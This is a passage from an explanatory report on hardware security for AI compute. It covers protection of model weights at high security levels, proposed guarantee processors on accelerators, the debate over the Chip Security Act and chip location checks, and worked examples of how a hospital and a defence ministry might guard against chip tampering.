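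The report recommends several measures that protect the secrecy of model weights but not integrity. Trusted execution environments would protect weights in use. For Level 5, the report also calls for a device that did not yet exist, which would hold the weights and let users send requests but never release the weights. Banks already protect cryptographic keys in a similar way. The report also recommends physical limits on how much data can leave the network, so that a thief who got in would need a very long time to copy a large model.

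Later work on Level 5 gives more weight to sabotage. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage, and lists hardware security first among the programme's needs. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a first draft from March 2026, covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Its assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art.

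To withstand that, the draft asks for accelerators that:

- contain their own root of trust
- can deny the host computer access to their memory
- encrypt the links between chips
- run only approved code
- resist tampering at the places where data is unencrypted

Operators would test incoming parts for counterfeits and signs of tampering, and use several suppliers where feasible. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one compromised device would not expose it. The machines would have no connection to outside networks, and staff would work in buildings based on US standards for handling intelligence.

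Much of this takes years to arrange. Chip companies settle an accelerator's security features long before they sell it, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach them during design. The task force that wrote the draft wants the leading companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is a good list of protections to put in place, but it relies partly on inspections that can't yet rule out a small trojan.

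RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, for data centres that only run finished models. Designers would divide the system into separate parts and connect them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. They would limit each critical component to the few functions it needs and verify it mathematically. RAND says operators could build such centres now with proven technology, but it also recommends detailed design and prototypes, so the complete system remains a proposal. The centres would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and few people could enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

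### A processor that watches the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., April 2025) proposes putting a second processor, called a guarantee processor, next to each AI accelerator to check how people use it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. The guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and everything outside it, and would have access to the data and instructions that pass in either direction. A secure enclosure would surround both chips and the accelerator's memory. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase their keys and could also permanently disable the accelerator.

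The owner could then prove, for example, that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing how it was trained. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking unlicensed large training runs. The owner alone might set these rules, or a group of governments might have to agree on them. The design would be open so that rival countries could examine it, and each side would have to be satisfied with how the factories made and delivered the devices.

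A companion report, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compares four ways to introduce such a system.

| Approach | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer | Fastest, and outsiders can write it | Relies on the trusted execution environment already in the server |
| New firmware for existing chips | Fast, and harder to replace than software | Needs the manufacturer's help, and auditors can't easily check a proprietary chip |
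| Extra hardware added to existing servers | Needs less help from the chip designer | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| Hardware built into the accelerator | Best security and access to data | Takes years and can't reach existing chips |

Adding hardware is the most interesting option for integrity. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the accelerator's network card with one that contains the guarantee processor, so that all traffic must pass through it. They argue that this would allow reliable checks without trusting what happens inside the accelerator. A small trusted chip on that path could record the inputs and outputs, and other machines could rerun a random sample of the computations. This sampling would still be unlikely to catch a single rare false answer.

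Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add built-in hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034. The proposal aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, so only the quicker and less secure versions could have come close to meeting that date.

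Nobody knows yet what the system would cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the plan. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion respectively. A prototype that showed the real cost would be more useful than these estimates.

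### The dispute over built-in controls

US politicians want a much simpler control, mainly to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, supports the bill. It argues that without location checks, officials must either block many legitimate sales or allow widespread smuggling. It also says the checks would protect privacy and not enable government surveillance.

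One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

300 × *t* / 2

kilometres away. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts it within 600 kilometres. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. According to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, developers have demonstrated this kind of check on NVIDIA's H100.

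A location check is reliable only if the key and firmware that produce the reply are secure, because someone who had copied the key could answer from another place. The check also covers only custody, so a sabotaged chip in the right building would pass.

NVIDIA objects to controls that someone else can use without the owner's consent. Reber argues that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure and a flaw that users can't remove. He rejects the comparison with the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone, because that is optional software that the user controls.

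This is a strong argument against remote shutdown. Anyone who stole the shutdown key could halt hospitals, banks and power companies at once, and every audit of those systems would have to include the switch in its trusted computing base. The argument is weaker against a location check that the owner can see and that can't change what the chip does. Having an inspector count the chips in a data centre adds no vulnerability to them.

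The proposal for guarantee processors answers only part of the objection. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate so that nobody could set it off remotely. But they suggest that a guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it received a firmware update every three months or so. Whoever signed those updates could stop the chips by withholding one. Sharing that power among several governments would make abuse harder but not impossible.

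In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill in Congress, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account.

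### The law in December 2026

The location requirement was not yet law in early December 2026. A House committee had approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that would require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The House had not yet voted on it.

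Huizenga (2026) offered an earlier version of this requirement for the House bill in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The Commerce Department could choose among inspections at the customer's site, regular statements from a reliable company that it still had all its chips, timed replies to a trusted server, and other methods. The requirement would take effect within a year and apply only to exported data-centre chips.

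The amendment partly matches NVIDIA's position. It states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that confines a chip to one area, or physical hardware changes for checking location, but it doesn't forbid the department from using other powers to require them. Within two years, the department would also have to study ways to prevent tampering, including whether those methods might introduce new weaknesses.

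Critics on the other side find this too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version requires only "periodic" inspections, which a company can prepare for if the dates are predictable. Rehman also notes that the deadline for the basic checks grew from 180 days in the 2025 bill to a year, and that stronger checks might not be compulsory until about four years after the law passed.

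None of these provisions would require anyone to show that a chip computes correctly. On-site inspections would contribute most to integrity, but only if inspectors also looked for signs of tampering while they counted.

### A hospital and a defence ministry

How much of the coverage table a buyer can implement depends on who might attack it and whether the buyer controls the machines. For example, a hospital might rent a language model in a cloud to summarise patients' records, while a state might run a military model in its own building.

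| Part or stage | Hospital | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and licensed blocks | Accepts the risk | Covers part of it by using chips from two designers |
| Fabrication | Accepts the risk | Covers part of it through random purchases and a small inspected sample |
| Packaging and memory | Covers accidents by requiring error correction | Covers accidents, and inspects a sample for sabotage |
| Boards | Relies on the cloud company | Inspects every board |
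| Management controllers | Asks for evidence of independent review | Reviews the firmware and isolates the controllers |
| Accelerator firmware | Checks signed reports | Checks signed reports against a list of its own chips |
| Network and storage devices | Encrypts its data | Encrypts its data and disconnects the site from outside networks |
| Physical custody | Relies on the cloud company | Uses guards, sealed enclosures and a two-person rule |
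| Repair and disposal | Relies on the cloud company | Rechecks every repaired machine and destroys old parts |

The hospital can't open a server and lacks the expertise to inspect one. Its most likely attackers are criminals who work through the network, so it makes sense to focus on firmware, encryption and settings. It can rent a whole GPU in confidential mode, check the signed reports, and require error correction in the contract. These measures give it little protection from the cloud company itself, so it has to accept that risk or buy its own machines.

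The hospital can also repeat some requests with another cloud company that uses a different designer's chips. Suppose it sends 20,000 requests a day at one cent each and repeats 2% of them. The 400 extra requests cost $4 a day. If one answer in 1,000 is false and the comparison always exposes it, the hospital has a 33% chance of finding one in a day and a 94% chance in a week. The comparison is most precise for a model with public weights, because the hospital can compare the two runs word by word.

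Repeating requests also means that a second company would handle patients' records, although the hospital could first remove names and dates from the sample. The sample would probably not catch a single false answer about one patient. To guard against such an error, the hospital needs protection outside the AI system, such as a pharmacist or a conventional program that checks every dose against fixed limits.

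The state faces better attackers but has many more options. It can buy chips without revealing who they are for, pick them at random, and keep them under guard from delivery to destruction. The kind of building RAND describes would suit it, since soldiers can accept limits on connectivity and visitors that would drive away ordinary customers. Because the software is fixed, the state can't simply download a correction when someone discovers a flaw.

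Assurance remains weakest for design and fabrication. At the speed of the published 28 nm experiment, imaging ten accelerators would take about 70 microscope-years. If all ten were clean, a state could be 95% confident only that fewer than about a quarter of the batch had been altered. Most states therefore have to accept some risk from a foreign designer or factory.

The state can reduce that risk by running every critical request on two accelerators from different designers and acting only if the outputs match. But commanders have to decide beforehand what happens if the outputs differ, since a mismatch may occur during an attack. If the system then does nothing, an adversary who has compromised only one chip can stop it at the worst moment. The state therefore needs a third machine, or people trained to decide without the model.
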